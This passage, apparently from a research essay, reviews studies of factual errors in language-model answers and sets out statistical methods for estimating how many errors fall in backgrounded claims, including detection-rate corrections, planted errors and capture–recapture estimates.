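$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

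Here $d_t$ is the value for claim $t$ (one or zero) minus the average for that biography, $N$ is the number of claims and $k$ is the distance between the claims compared. A positive $r_1$ means that errors tend to occur next to other errors. $r_1$ was only about 0.1, and the correlation was close to zero at greater distances.

They also planted errors in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The planted errors lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed (90.8% before, 91.2% after). This is good evidence that a minor wrong detail doesn't make the rest of a biography less accurate. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because little else in Ford's life story depends on his exact birthday, while a false occupation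 might lead to more errors.

The amount of preceding text didn't affect precision either. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words on a person's career after a section on another topic, the career section's precision stayed at about 92.5% whether the earlier section was short or long. But precision fell when the model had to write more about one topic. Separate 400-word texts on early life and on career had a combined precision of 86.0%, compared with 88.3% when each topic got 200 words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and fills the space with less certain ones.

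Some of those less certain claims may be true but hard to find in a source. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, had models list facts as triples, such as (Robbie Ryan, date of birth, 1977), and recorded whether sources supported each triple, contradicted it or did neither. For well-known subjects, they requested 5 to 10 triples in the shortest lists and 100 to 200 in the longest. For DeepSeek V3.2, the supported share fell from 55.6% in the shortest lists to 32.1% in the longest, and the contradicted share fell from 11.3% to 6.9%. Among the triples that sources either supported or contradicted, about 17% were contradicted in the shortest lists and 18% in the longest. The drop in precision therefore came almost entirely from triples that sources neither supported nor contradicted. Lists of triples aren't prose, and Zhao and colleagues searched more widely for each claim,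 but precision can fall in longer answers without false claims becoming more common at the same rate.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found a much steeper decline when five factual questions about a topic were put into one request. The 16 open models tested had 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They got the first requested fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%, a loss of about five percentage points per fact. Almost all did better when asked the same questions one at a time.

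If accuracy falls evenly from the first fact to the fifth, the last fact accounts for 24% of the errors and the first for 16%. With no decline, each would account for 20%. So even a large difference in error rates changes these shares only slightly.

Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. After four correct answers the models got the next one right 57% of the time, but after three wrong answers only 24% of the time. ul Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that errors cascade, but a simpler explanation is that some topics may have been easier than others. Half of the topics came from the most viewed pages on Wikipedia and half from the least viewed. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer influences another. Its accuracy would be about 60% after four correct answers and 24% after three wrong ones, close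 to the reported figures. The autocorrelation that Zhao and colleagues calculated largely avoids this problem, because it compares each claim with the average for its own biography.

### Why late does not mean backgrounded

In the experiment with five questions, the user asks for every fact, so an error in the fifth is as central as an error in the first. A model that answers "The treaty dates from 1921" also makes the wrong year the main point of the sentence. The decline therefore occurs with no change in relevance and probably little change in backgrounding.

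In GPT-4o's biographies, too, the first sentence was the most accurate part, at 97.1%, and precision fell to 92.0% in the second. But first sentences like the one about Harrison Ford put the date of birth in a participial phrase (one built around a form like "born" or "working"). If backgrounded claims were the main reason for low precision, sentences like this shouldn't be the most accurate.

The topic of a passage can matter more than its position. If the career texts were about 92.5% accurate in both experiments and the two topics produced similar numbers of claims, the 88.3% accuracy for early life and career together implies that the early life texts were about 84% accurate. A biography normally covers early life first, so its earlier part could well contain more errors than its later part.

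The penicillin answer also shows that position and backgrounding are independent. Its first error, the wrong year of Fleming's return, is in the opening relative clause, before the main point of the first sentence. In the version with short sentences, the error "The team was at Cambridge" comes last and is a main point. Reversing the order of those sentences would change the positions of the errors without putting any of them in the background.

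### Complex sentences

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, looked more directly at the structure of sentences that contain errors. They studied 3,138 sentences from 293 machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports, in which annotators had already labelled the errors with FRANK's categories. They used a parser to divide the summaries into the units of Rhetorical Structure Theory, which are mostly clauses.

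They don't name the systems that wrote these summaries. Another group released annotated summaries of the same two kinds of documents in 2022, so the systems probably date from that year or earlier, and their sentences may differ from those of current chatbots.

Of the sentences with a circumstance error, such as a wrong time or place, 84% consisted of several units, compared with 69% of the error-free sentences. This is weak evidence that such errors are more common in complex sentences, because the 84% is 11 of 13 sentences. If circumstance errors were no more likely in complex sentences, 11 or more of the 13 would still be complex about 18% of the time. The figure for entity errors, 79%, is more reliable because it is based on 117 errors.

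Longer sentences also contain more claims, so they have more chances to go wrong. The published percentages and counts make it possible to estimate error rates. The table treats each of the 320 errors as a separate sentence:

| Structure of the sentence | With an error | Without an error | Error rate | Error rate without grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 52 | 648 | 7.4% | 4.3% |
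| Several units | 233 | 1,944 | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| Parser could not isolate the sentence | 35 | 225 | 13.5% | 11.8% |

Sentences with several units had errors more often. But suppose each unit of a two-unit sentence went wrong as often as a one-unit sentence does. The sentence would then contain an error with probability

$$1-(1-0.074)^2 \approx 14\%$$

which is more than the 10.7% in the table. Without the grammar errors, which say little about facts, the same calculation gives 8.4%, exactly the observed rate. Since some of these sentences have three or more units, length alone could explain the whole difference. There is no sign here that a claim becomes less reliable because it shares a sentence with others.

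Zhong and Litman also report that 62% of the one-unit sentences with errors were satellites, meaning that they supported another part of the text, rather than nuclei. By the estimate above, that is about 32 of 52 sentences. They don't report the proportion among correct one-unit sentences, and without it the 62% can't show whether satellites are more error-prone:

| Satellites among correct one-unit sentences (assumed) | Error rate of satellites | Error rate of nuclei |
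|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| 62% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 6.6% | 9.3% |

Even the first row wouldn't show that backgrounded claims are less accurate, because a claim in a satellite can still be the main point of its sentence. This can happen when a sentence has only one unit, which can be a satellite only in relation to other sentences. For example, "The team was at Cambridge" would probably count as a satellite because it elaborates on the sentence before it, but a reader can deny it with a plain "No".

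One of Zhong and Litman's tests comes closer to the question for sentences of any length. For each unit, they counted the satellites on the path from the top of the discourse tree, which represents the whole text, down to that unit. Sentences with errors had slightly higher counts, but the difference was significant only after adjusting for the depth of the tree (p = 0.11 before, p = 0.03 after). This is weak evidence because it was one of six tests. Each sentence also receives the highest count of any of its units, so long sentences tend to get higher counts even if their individual clauses are no more likely to be satellites.

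Their depth score, which is higher for sentences whose content remains important closer to the top of the tree, gave a much clearer result. Sentences with errors scored lower. Sentence length can't easily explain this, because a sentence takes the score of its best unit, which tends to give long sentences higher scores. So errors seem to be more common in sentences that matter less to the summary. This resembles the difference between central and peripheral claims more than backgrounding, because the score describes a sentence's role in the text rather than a claim's role in its sentence.

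Zhong and Litman used the depth score to improve error detection. If a detector gives sentence $i$ a support score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, they replace it with

$$f(s_i) = s_i^{\,1+(\bar{x}-x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the sentence's depth score and $\bar{x}$ is the average for the summary. A sentence with a support score of 0.8 and a depth score 0.3 below average drops to 0.75. Together with a similar adjustment for complex sentences, this raised the AUC of the detector AlignScore from 77.5% to 81.2% on summaries of scientific papers. Averaged over five collections of documents, however, it made practically no difference (65.8% before, 65.7% after). Discourse structure is a weak clue to where errors are.

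A small analysis of news summaries in the same paper is more relevant to backgrounding because it assigns errors to units instead of whole sentences. It covers 61 errors by BART and Pegasus, two summarisation models that predate ChatGPT. Of 31 errors that misrepresented the article, 18 were in satellites that gave the source of a statement, like "Mr. Watkins said". Most errors that added outside information were in nuclei. If the other 30 errors all added outside information, between 30% and 52% of the 61 were in satellites. But Koev's small survey suggested that attributions aren't necessarily backgrounded, so this range isn't an estimate of the backgrounded share.

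### Dates, names and places

Dates and places often appear in modifiers and asides. If they were also wrong more often than other details, claims in these positions would have a higher error rate than main points. Testing this requires an error rate for each type of detail.

The most recent large dataset is from Giordano and Razniewski, who tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in September and October 2026. A language model judged 1,000 triples per model in each of five runs, or 100,000 in total. Sources contradicted 7.0% of the triples and neither supported nor contradicted 43.8%. Excluding the undecided triples, 12.5% were wrong. The contradicted share of all triples ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The judging model agreed with people 83% of the time in a small check, so modest differences between models may not be meaningful.

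Sources most often contradicted claims with the predicates "instance of" (what kind of thing something is) and "located in". Dates of birth and death, countries, nationalities and birthplaces came next, followed by the directors and actors of films. For example, one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970.

This ranking is by number of errors, not error rate, so "instance of" may come first only because the instructions required at least one such triple for every named subject. The study does give rates by subject area. For GPT-5.4, sources contradicted 7.5% of the triples about locations and 2.3% of those about plants. These rates don't show how often each type of detail is wrong, because a triple about a plant can contain a date and one about a town can contain a person's name.

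Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied long prose answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark names, dates, places, citations and similar details as supported or not. In answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the most common marked items were dates, people and organisations, but these counts include correct items as well as errors. The prompts for many of the answers asked for as many specific details as possible, so ordinary answers probably contain fewer such details.

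Dividing the errors of each type by the number of items of that type would give a rate, but mistakes by the labelling model would distort it. In a test with planted errors, the procedure of Obeso and colleagues caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct items. If $t$ is the true error rate, the rate it reports is therefore about

$$a = 0.806\,t + 0.158\,(1-t)$$

Suppose the procedure flagged 30% of the dates and 20% of the names. Solving for $t$ gives true error rates of about 22% and 6%, so dates would be wrong more than three times as often as names, compared with one and a half times as often going by the flagged rates. This correction assumes that the procedure checks every type of detail equally well. If dates are easier to look up than citations, for instance, each type needs its own correction.

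Some errors also have no single type. For example, the labelling model marked the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, but the statement would be false if the person joined in another year or never joined. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational. Assigning them to dates or organisations would be arbitrary, and leaving them out would make the count incomplete.

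Reliable rates for each type would still not show whether being in the background makes a claim less accurate. The false triple about Robbie Ryan could become "Ryan was born in 1977" or "Ryan, born in 1977, is a cinematographer", and the type of detail is the same in both. The overall error rate of backgrounded claims depends on which types they contain:

$$e_B = \sum_k w_k\, e_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the proportion of backgrounded claims that are of type $k$, and $e_k$ is the error rate of that type. Suppose 12% of dates and 4% of all other claims are wrong, wherever they appear. If half of the backgrounded claims are dates but only a tenth of the main points are, the error rates are 8% in the background and 4.8% for main points. The background would look much less reliable even though backgrounding a date had no effect on the date's accuracy. To separate the effect of position from that of claim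 type, researchers would have to compare backgrounded dates with dates that are main points, and do the same for names and places.

### Subordinate clauses in model prose

The number of details a model puts in the background depends on how it builds its sentences. In Zhong and Litman's summaries, about 69% of sentences had several units. This is at best a rough estimate of how many sentences contain a backgrounded claim. It could be too high, because two main clauses joined by "and" count as several units, or too low, because a phrase such as "at Cambridge" doesn't count as a unit.

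Zhao and colleagues print two GPT-4o answers about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, one of about 100 words and one of about 200, which provide anecdotal evidence about chatbot prose. Three of the five sentences in the shorter answer contain a relative clause or a participial phrase. In the printed part of the longer answer, five of six sentences contain one of these or another subordinate clause.

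Both answers give Kakru's date and place of birth in a phrase that begins with "Born on". These claims are clearly backgrounded, since negating the sentence leaves them intact and a plain "No" wouldn't deny them. But most of the other subordinate clauses and participial phrases contain vague praise that would be hard to fact-check, such as "eventually gaining recognition for his expertise and dedication".

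Zhao and colleagues single out one error in the longer answer: "In 2009, he was elevated to the position of Chief Justice". The shorter answer has him in that post from February 2010. The sentence with the error is the only printed sentence of the longer answer without a subordinate clause. One error can't establish a general pattern, but these answers show why researchers need to count how many subordinate clauses contain a checkable claim, as well as the total number of subordinate clauses.

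## How to estimate the backgrounded share of errors

Measuring the backgrounded share requires a new study, because sentence structure, position and type of detail are poor substitutes for looking at each error in its sentence. Much of the study is ordinary annotation work, such as collecting answers, finding the errors and labeling each one. But people and programs miss errors, and if they miss a larger fraction of backgrounded errors than of others, the measured share will be too low.

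### Choosing questions and answers

The backgrounded share describes only the answers it was measured on, so researchers have to decide in advance which questions, models and languages to cover, how long the answers may be, and whether the models can search the web.

Questions from real users are the best choice if the result should describe ordinary use, but questions written for the study are easier to check. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared error rates across 30 languages using 51,133 questions that GPT-4 wrote based on Wikipedia articles. In a manual check of five languages, the article contained the answer in 98% of cases. However, the article may not cover a model's side remarks, so checkers would have to search more widely before calling a backgrounded claim false.

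The answers should be a random sample, including ones that look fine. A sample of answers with user-reported errors would favour the errors users notice, which may well be mostly in main points. It also makes sense to sample questions that ask for a name or a date separately from open-ended ones, since the two kinds produce very different mixtures of claims.

### Marking each error once

Counting failed claims can overcount errors, because one mistake can make several claims fail. Annotators can avoid this by writing down the smallest edits that would make the text true, each with a short description of what is wrong. In the penicillin answer, the first two edits change "1929" to "1928" and "Cambridge" to "Oxford". The third replaces "regretted that he had never published the finding" with "published the finding in 1929". This edit fixes both the false presupposition and the unsupported claim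 about regret, so they count as one error.

This rule needs an addition for cases like one in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. A summary states that, following a record number of sales, the police investigated Amazon for a month and ordered it to cease operations. According to the source, the company was Philips, and the police let it continue operating. The source doesn't mention a record. Splitting the summary into claims gives three false ones, but they don't correspond one-to-one with the three errors. For instance, "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is wrong about both the company and the order.

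Under the smallest-edit rule, the false record is a backgrounded error and the false order is a main-point error. The wrong company name is harder to classify because changing it fixes both the main point and the backgrounded claim about whose sales they were. It is reasonable to count such an error as a main-point error, since a reader who checks the main point would come across it.

The description is useful because annotators often mark different words for the same error. In this example they could highlight "record number of sales", "record number" or just "record". With a description, someone can tell that all three refer to the same mistake. Framing errors should go on a separate list.

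### Labelling claims without knowing the verdict

A different group of annotators should then decide which claims are backgrounded, using the negation and denial tests described earlier. They need the question, the full answer and a list that mixes correct and incorrect claims, but they should not know which claims are correct. Otherwise, someone who thinks an error is trivial may be more likely to call it backgrounded.

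Annotators who know the subject will still recognise some errors. Researchers can hide many of these by showing annotators the corrected text, because changing 1929 to 1928, for example, does not affect whether the year is backgrounded. This won't work for the false presupposition about publication, because correcting it changes the structure of the sentence.

Annotators can also use the correct claims in the list to calculate separate error rates for backgrounded claims and other claims. Suppose they find 200 errors among 4,000 claims, and 90 of the errors, or 45%, are backgrounded. They then label a random sample of 500 correct claims and find that 150, or 30%, are backgrounded. If that proportion holds for all 3,800 correct claims, 1,140 are backgrounded and 2,660 are not. The error rate is then 90 out of 1,230, or 7.3%, for backgrounded claims and 110 out of 2,770, or 4.0%, for the others.

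Researchers can label each claim for grammatical embedding, rhetorical role and relevance to the question. This adds some work, but it lets them report the backgrounded share of errors under every definition of background. Two people should label each claim independently, and the results should include the range described earlier for unclear cases.

### How missed errors distort the share

The detection probability is the chance that a checker registers an error that is there. If $o$ is the observed backgrounded share, $d_b$ the detection probability for backgrounded errors and $d_f$ the one for all other errors, the corrected share is

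$$\frac{o/d_b}{o/d_b + (1-o)/d_f}$$

Dividing the number of errors found of each type by the checker's detection rate for that type gives an estimate of the total, including the errors it missed. Suppose a checker finds 100 errors, 40 of them backgrounded, and detects 50% of backgrounded errors but 90% of the others. There were about $40/0.5 = 80$ backgrounded errors and $60/0.9 \approx 67$ others. The estimated backgrounded share is therefore 54.5%, compared with 40% among the errors the checker found.

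Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A careless checker who finds 20% of both kinds still reports the right share, apart from chance. The next table shows the corrected share for an observed 40%:

| Detection of backgrounded errors relative to others ($d_b/d_f$) | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 35% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 73% |

Backgrounded errors may sometimes be easier to find than errors in main clauses. For example, a date in an aside may be easier to look up than a sweeping statement in a main clause.

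### How many errors checkers miss

Checkers miss many errors of all kinds. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to medical questions and split them into sections at line breaks. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors, and so did GPT-5. Other people then judged the disputed sections. A single annotator found only 20% to 21% of the sections with errors, as measured against those judgements, while GPT-5 found 71% to 80%.

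The annotators also rated each answer as a whole. Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

Language models can also be poor at finding errors, especially when they have no source to consult. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, used programs to replace words and numbers in Japanese newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark what was wrong. Its marks were correct 78.7% of the time, but it found only 38.8% of the errors, for a word-level F1 of 52.0%. Newer models, or the same model with access to a search engine, may do better.

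Iwamoto and colleagues give an example of a backgrounded error in a sentence about how many teams took part in the football World Cup between 1982 and 1994. The replacement changed the host of the 1994 tournament from the United States to Brazil. They report results by type of error and by difficulty, but not by place in the sentence. GPT-5.4 did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text and much worse on those that required outside knowledge.

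*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a smaller test in which researchers deliberately put errors into a table of information about published studies. The language model that checked the table caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all the entries that the researchers had assigned to the wrong study or column, and cited page numbers for them.

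| Checker | Material | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotator (Cecil and Freedman) | Sections of medical answers | 20% to 21% |
| GPT-5 (Cecil and Freedman) | Sections of medical answers | 71% to 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (Iwamoto and colleagues) | Altered words in news articles | 38.8% |
| Language model (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*) | Wrong publication dates | 1 of 10 |

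The closest evidence that people miss details more often than main points comes from the ten scientists who evaluated answers about their own papers for Martin-Boyle and colleagues. They first commented freely, then went through a list of 34 questions about possible errors. In their free comments, eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point, but only one noticed made-up citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. With the list, eight found such details according to the study's results table, although the text names only five.

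Citation details are usually backgrounded, so this result suggests that $d_b$ can be much lower than $d_f$ even for experts. The study doesn't measure either probability, because it counted scientists who noticed a kind of error at least once, not the proportion of errors they found. Everyone saw the list second, so part of the improvement could come from having more time. The scientists also found the list tiring, which may have made them notice less towards the end.

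A new study should give checkers a list that includes relative clauses, appositions, presuppositions and citations. Checkers would then probably detect more of the backgrounded errors, but researchers would still have to measure the detection probability.

### False alarms

Checkers also flag claims that are correct. The simplest remedy is to have a second person confirm every flagged error before it enters the count, which takes far less work than checking all the claims again. If there are too many flags for that, researchers can confirm a sample and estimate the precision $P$, the proportion of flags that are right. The estimated number of errors is then

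$$\frac{P \times \text{number of flags}}{d}$$

for each kind of error. Take the 40 backgrounded and 60 other errors from before, and suppose that 75% of the first group and 90% of the second are real. That leaves 30 and 54. Dividing by the detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 60 of each, so the share is 50%, compared with 54.5% without the adjustment for false alarms.

ul Islam and colleagues used this formula in their multilingual study. They trained a detector to mark hallucinated words, measured its precision and detection probability in each language, and corrected the number of marked words accordingly. For German, the detector had a precision of 58.2% and found 74.1% of the hallucinated words that human annotators had marked. Every 1,000 marked words therefore count as about 786. For Arabic, with 74.0% and 53.4%, they count as about 1,385.

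The correction can change the results a lot. The study reports the highest hallucination rate for Hebrew (16.8% of words) and the lowest for Sindhi (5.8%). But the detector found only 33% of the hallucinated words in the Hebrew test data, so the correction multiplies the Hebrew rate by about two and a half. Without the correction, the rates are roughly 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi. Most of the difference between the two languages therefore comes from the detection estimates, and if the estimate for Hebrew is too low, the published Hebrew rate is too high.

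Those estimates are uncertain because the Hebrew test had no human labels. GPT-4 wrote the test passages and inserted the errors, and its record of those errors was the answer key. In the five languages that also had human labels, the rates corrected using GPT-4's record correlated at 0.83 with those corrected using the human labels. ul Islam and colleagues consider this good enough to rely on GPT-4's record in the languages without human labels. But rates can correlate strongly and still differ greatly in size. Based on the published precision and detection figures, the German rate would be about a third higher with GPT-4's record than with the human labels, and the Arabic rate would be 10% lower.

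Precision also depends on how common errors are. A checker that finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims has a precision of 87% if 30% of the claims are wrong, but only 46% if 5% are. So precision measured on passages full of planted errors, as in the multilingual study, may not hold for ordinary answers.

The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem by using the false alarm rate instead of precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for results from automatic judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. It is the general form of the correction used earlier for dates and names. If $p$ is the proportion of claims that the checker flags, $q_1$ the detection probability and $q_0$ the proportion of correct claims that the checker leaves alone, the true error rate is

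$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a set of answers has 1,000 backgrounded claims and 2,000 other claims. A checker flags 9.5% of the first group and 9.25% of the second, so the two look almost equally accurate. The checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims in both groups, but it detects only 50% of the errors in backgrounded claims, compared with 90% of the errors in other claims. The formula gives true error rates of 10% and 5%. Each group therefore has 100 errors, so the backgrounded share is 50%, although only 34% of the flags were in backgrounded claims.

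*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In this example, the denominator for backgrounded claims is only 0.45. If the checker wrongly flags 7% of correct backgrounded claims instead of 5%, their true error rate is 5.8% rather than 10%. The same paper notes that using one set of $q_0$ and $q_1$ for several models assumes that the checker performs equally well on all of them. A comparison between two chatbots could be inaccurate if one writes longer sentences and the checker has more trouble with those.

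### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure detection probabilities is to put known errors into correct answers and count how many a checker finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used this method to test language models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. In one case, the altered abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up, while the results section still gave the original figure of 2.25.

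To compare backgrounded errors with others, researchers should write each false claim in two ways. One answer could contain "Fleming, who returned to his laboratory in September 1929, discovered penicillin", and another "Fleming returned to his laboratory in September 1929. He discovered penicillin." Each checker sees only one version. Since the fact, the mistake and the source are the same, any difference in detection beyond chance must come from how the sentences present the claim. This would be the first direct test of whether checkers overlook backgrounded errors because they are backgrounded.

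The planted errors used for the correction should also resemble real errors in type. If most real backgrounded errors are wrong dates, a test of mostly false presuppositions would give the wrong $d_b$.

Planting errors well takes some care. Iwamoto and colleagues replaced every occurrence of a word in an article so that contradictions in the text wouldn't reveal the error, and they kept false years within five years of the true ones. Even so, they found 30 test cases in which the text was still correct after the replacement. Researchers should also leave many answers unaltered, because checkers who expect an error in every answer will search harder than usual.

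Planted errors may still be easier to find than real ones. When Iwamoto and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors that the newspaper had printed and later corrected, its word-level F1 was 16.9%, compared with 52.0% on planted errors. In the multilingual study, annotators thought about 47% of the errors they marked were unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader.

If planted errors are easier to find than real ones, this distorts the estimated count of backgrounded errors more than their estimated share. For example, if checkers find 60% of planted backgrounded errors and 90% of other planted errors, but only 40% and 60% of the real ones, the first detection rate is two-thirds of the second in both cases, so correcting with either pair of rates gives the same share. The share is wrong only if planting makes one kind of error easier to find by a larger factor than it does the other.

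### Checking a subsample thoroughly

Another option is to use real errors and have experts check a random subsample of the answers as thoroughly as possible. The detection probability is then the proportion of the errors the experts found that the ordinary checkers had also found. This avoids artificial errors, but it relies on the experts finding nearly every error.

Ordinary annotation can miss many errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* rechecked summaries that others had already annotated, by having a language model suggest as many further errors as it could and then reviewing the suggestions. The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries that had counted as correct contained at least one. The earlier annotation had therefore found at most 76% of the errors.

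Cecil and Freedman found a similar problem in MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers with expert labels. They selected sections that had no error label but that GPT-5 marked as wrong, and medical experts agreed with GPT-5 in 78% of cases. Some of these sections count as wrong only under a broader definition of error, such as one with a mistake about how to classify a cheese, but others could have caused harm.

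An incomplete answer key can also make a good checker look useless. When Cecil and Freedman limited the answer key to sections on which all human annotators agreed, GPT-5's precision was 2%. It was 90% against the labels from the later review, because most of its apparent false alarms were errors that the annotators had missed.

However, that review covered almost exclusively disputed sections, so it would rarely catch an error that everyone had missed. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the claims that nobody flagged, including presuppositions that a splitter may have left out.

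Experts don't always agree with each other either. When two medical experts judged the same disputed section, they agreed in 81% of cases, and two professional fact-checkers agreed in 67%. The experts saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before making their final judgement, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have influenced them. Having experts record their own findings before seeing the comments would be safer.

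### Estimating missed errors from two checkers

Capture–recapture can estimate the number of errors without a complete list of them. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. The method works for any search that two people carry out separately.

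Suppose two checkers read the same answers, and someone confirms that all the errors they report are real:

| | First checker | Second checker | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounded errors | 30 | 24 | 12 | 42 | 60 |
| Other errors | 45 | 40 | 36 | 49 | 50 |

The second checker found 24 backgrounded errors, and the first had found 12 of those. The first checker therefore seems to detect about half of all backgrounded errors. Since this checker found 30, there should be about 60 in total. In general, if the checkers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors and $m$ of them are the same, the estimate is

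$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the other errors, this gives $45 \times 40 / 36 = 50$. Of the 91 errors that at least one checker found, 42 (46%) are backgrounded, but the estimated share is 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. The first checker's list alone would have given 40%, because that checker found an estimated 50% of the backgrounded errors and 90% of the others. This is the same correction as in the earlier example, except that the detection probabilities now come from the overlap between the checkers.

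The overlap is often a small number, which makes the estimate uncertain. With 10 joint finds instead of 12, the estimate would be 72 backgrounded errors, a share of 59%. With 14, it would be 51 errors, a share of 51%. A record of the smallest edits helps researchers decide whether two checkers found the same error or two different ones in the same sentence. The record of joint finds is worth keeping even though some methods don't need it. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops one such method for factory inspections but says estimates should be more precise when the joint finds are known.

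The formula assumes that one checker's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other checker found it. This fails if some errors are hard for everyone. For example, suppose there are 100 backgrounded errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each checker finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 45 in total. If the checkers work independently within each group, they will both find the same 32.5 errors on average. The estimate is then $45^2/32.5 \approx 62$, well below the true 100, because nearly all the errors found by both are easy ones, which makes the checkers look more thorough than they are.

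If there were also 100 other errors and we estimated their number correctly, the estimated backgrounded share would be 38% instead of 50%. False presuppositions could easily be this kind of hard error, since a checker who doesn't think to question them will miss them every time.

This bias appears in Cecil and Freedman's published figures. Across 1,741 equally weighted sections, on average, both annotators in a pair marked an error in 28.9 sections, and only one did in another 215.7. Each annotator therefore marked about 137 sections. The formula estimates that roughly 650 sections contain errors, close to the 629 that fact-checkers identified and the 703 that medical experts identified.

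But this close match is partly luck, because false alarms offset most of the estimate's downward bias. The medical experts judged 13% of the annotators' marks to be false alarms. Removing those, and assuming that all the joint marks were correct, lowers the estimate to about 490, or 30% below the experts' figure. Some of the joint marks may also refer to different errors in the same section, and correcting for this would lower the estimate further.

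Using two language models as the checkers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing models from different developers may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automatic judge.

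A person and a language model are probably a better pair, since in Cecil and Freedman's data each found errors that the other missed. But if they specialise too much, the bias goes the other way. A person who concentrates on presuppositions and a program that concentrates on dates would find few of the same errors, and the formula would then overestimate how many remain undiscovered.

With more than two checkers, researchers can use related methods such as the Chao92 estimator, which *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) applies to errors in databases. It uses how often different workers find the same errors to estimate how many remain undetected. It also assumes no false alarms, so someone would still have to confirm the reported errors first.

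Planted errors are a useful check on all these estimates. If two checkers together miss 30% of the planted presuppositions, but the capture–recapture estimate of their miss rate is only 10%, that estimate is too low.

### How many answers to check

If errors were independent of each other, the number needed to estimate a share $s$ within a margin $E$, with 95% confidence, would be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{E^2}$$

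A share near 50% needs the most errors. For a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is about 384.

Errors in the same answer are not independent, however. A model that writes one answer in long sentences full of asides may put all of its errors there in the background, so three errors from one answer tell us less than three from different answers. The usual remedy is to multiply $n$ by

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

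where $k$ is the average number of errors in an answer that has any, and $\rho$ measures how similar errors from the same answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than errors from different answers, and 1 if they always have the same status.

The final data in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* contain about 1.9 errors per faulty summary. No one has measured $\rho$ for backgrounding, but suppose it is 0.2. Then $D$ is 1.18, and the study needs about 453 errors, or 239 faulty answers. If the checkers find an error in 40% of answers, they would need to check about 600 answers.

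The small study of TikTok litigation documents mentioned earlier found three errors per faulty answer. At that rate, $D$ rises to 1.4 and a new study needs about 538 errors, which would come from about 179 faulty answers. If 30% of answers are faulty, as in the TikTok study, researchers again need about 600 answers in total. They need more if a few answers contain a large number of errors, so they should run a pilot with perhaps 100 answers to estimate $k$ and $\rho$.

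This calculation covers only the margin of error in the observed share, but the detection probabilities have margins of error too. With 200 planted errors of each kind, a $d_b$ of 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points and a $d_f$ of 90% by about four. For an observed share of 40% with a margin of five points, the corrected share would be 54.5%, with a range of roughly 48% to 61%. Planting more errors would narrow the range somewhat, but it would not remove any bias from differences between planted and real errors. Researchers can calculate the range from real data by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole answers, rather than single errors, and recalculating the share each time.

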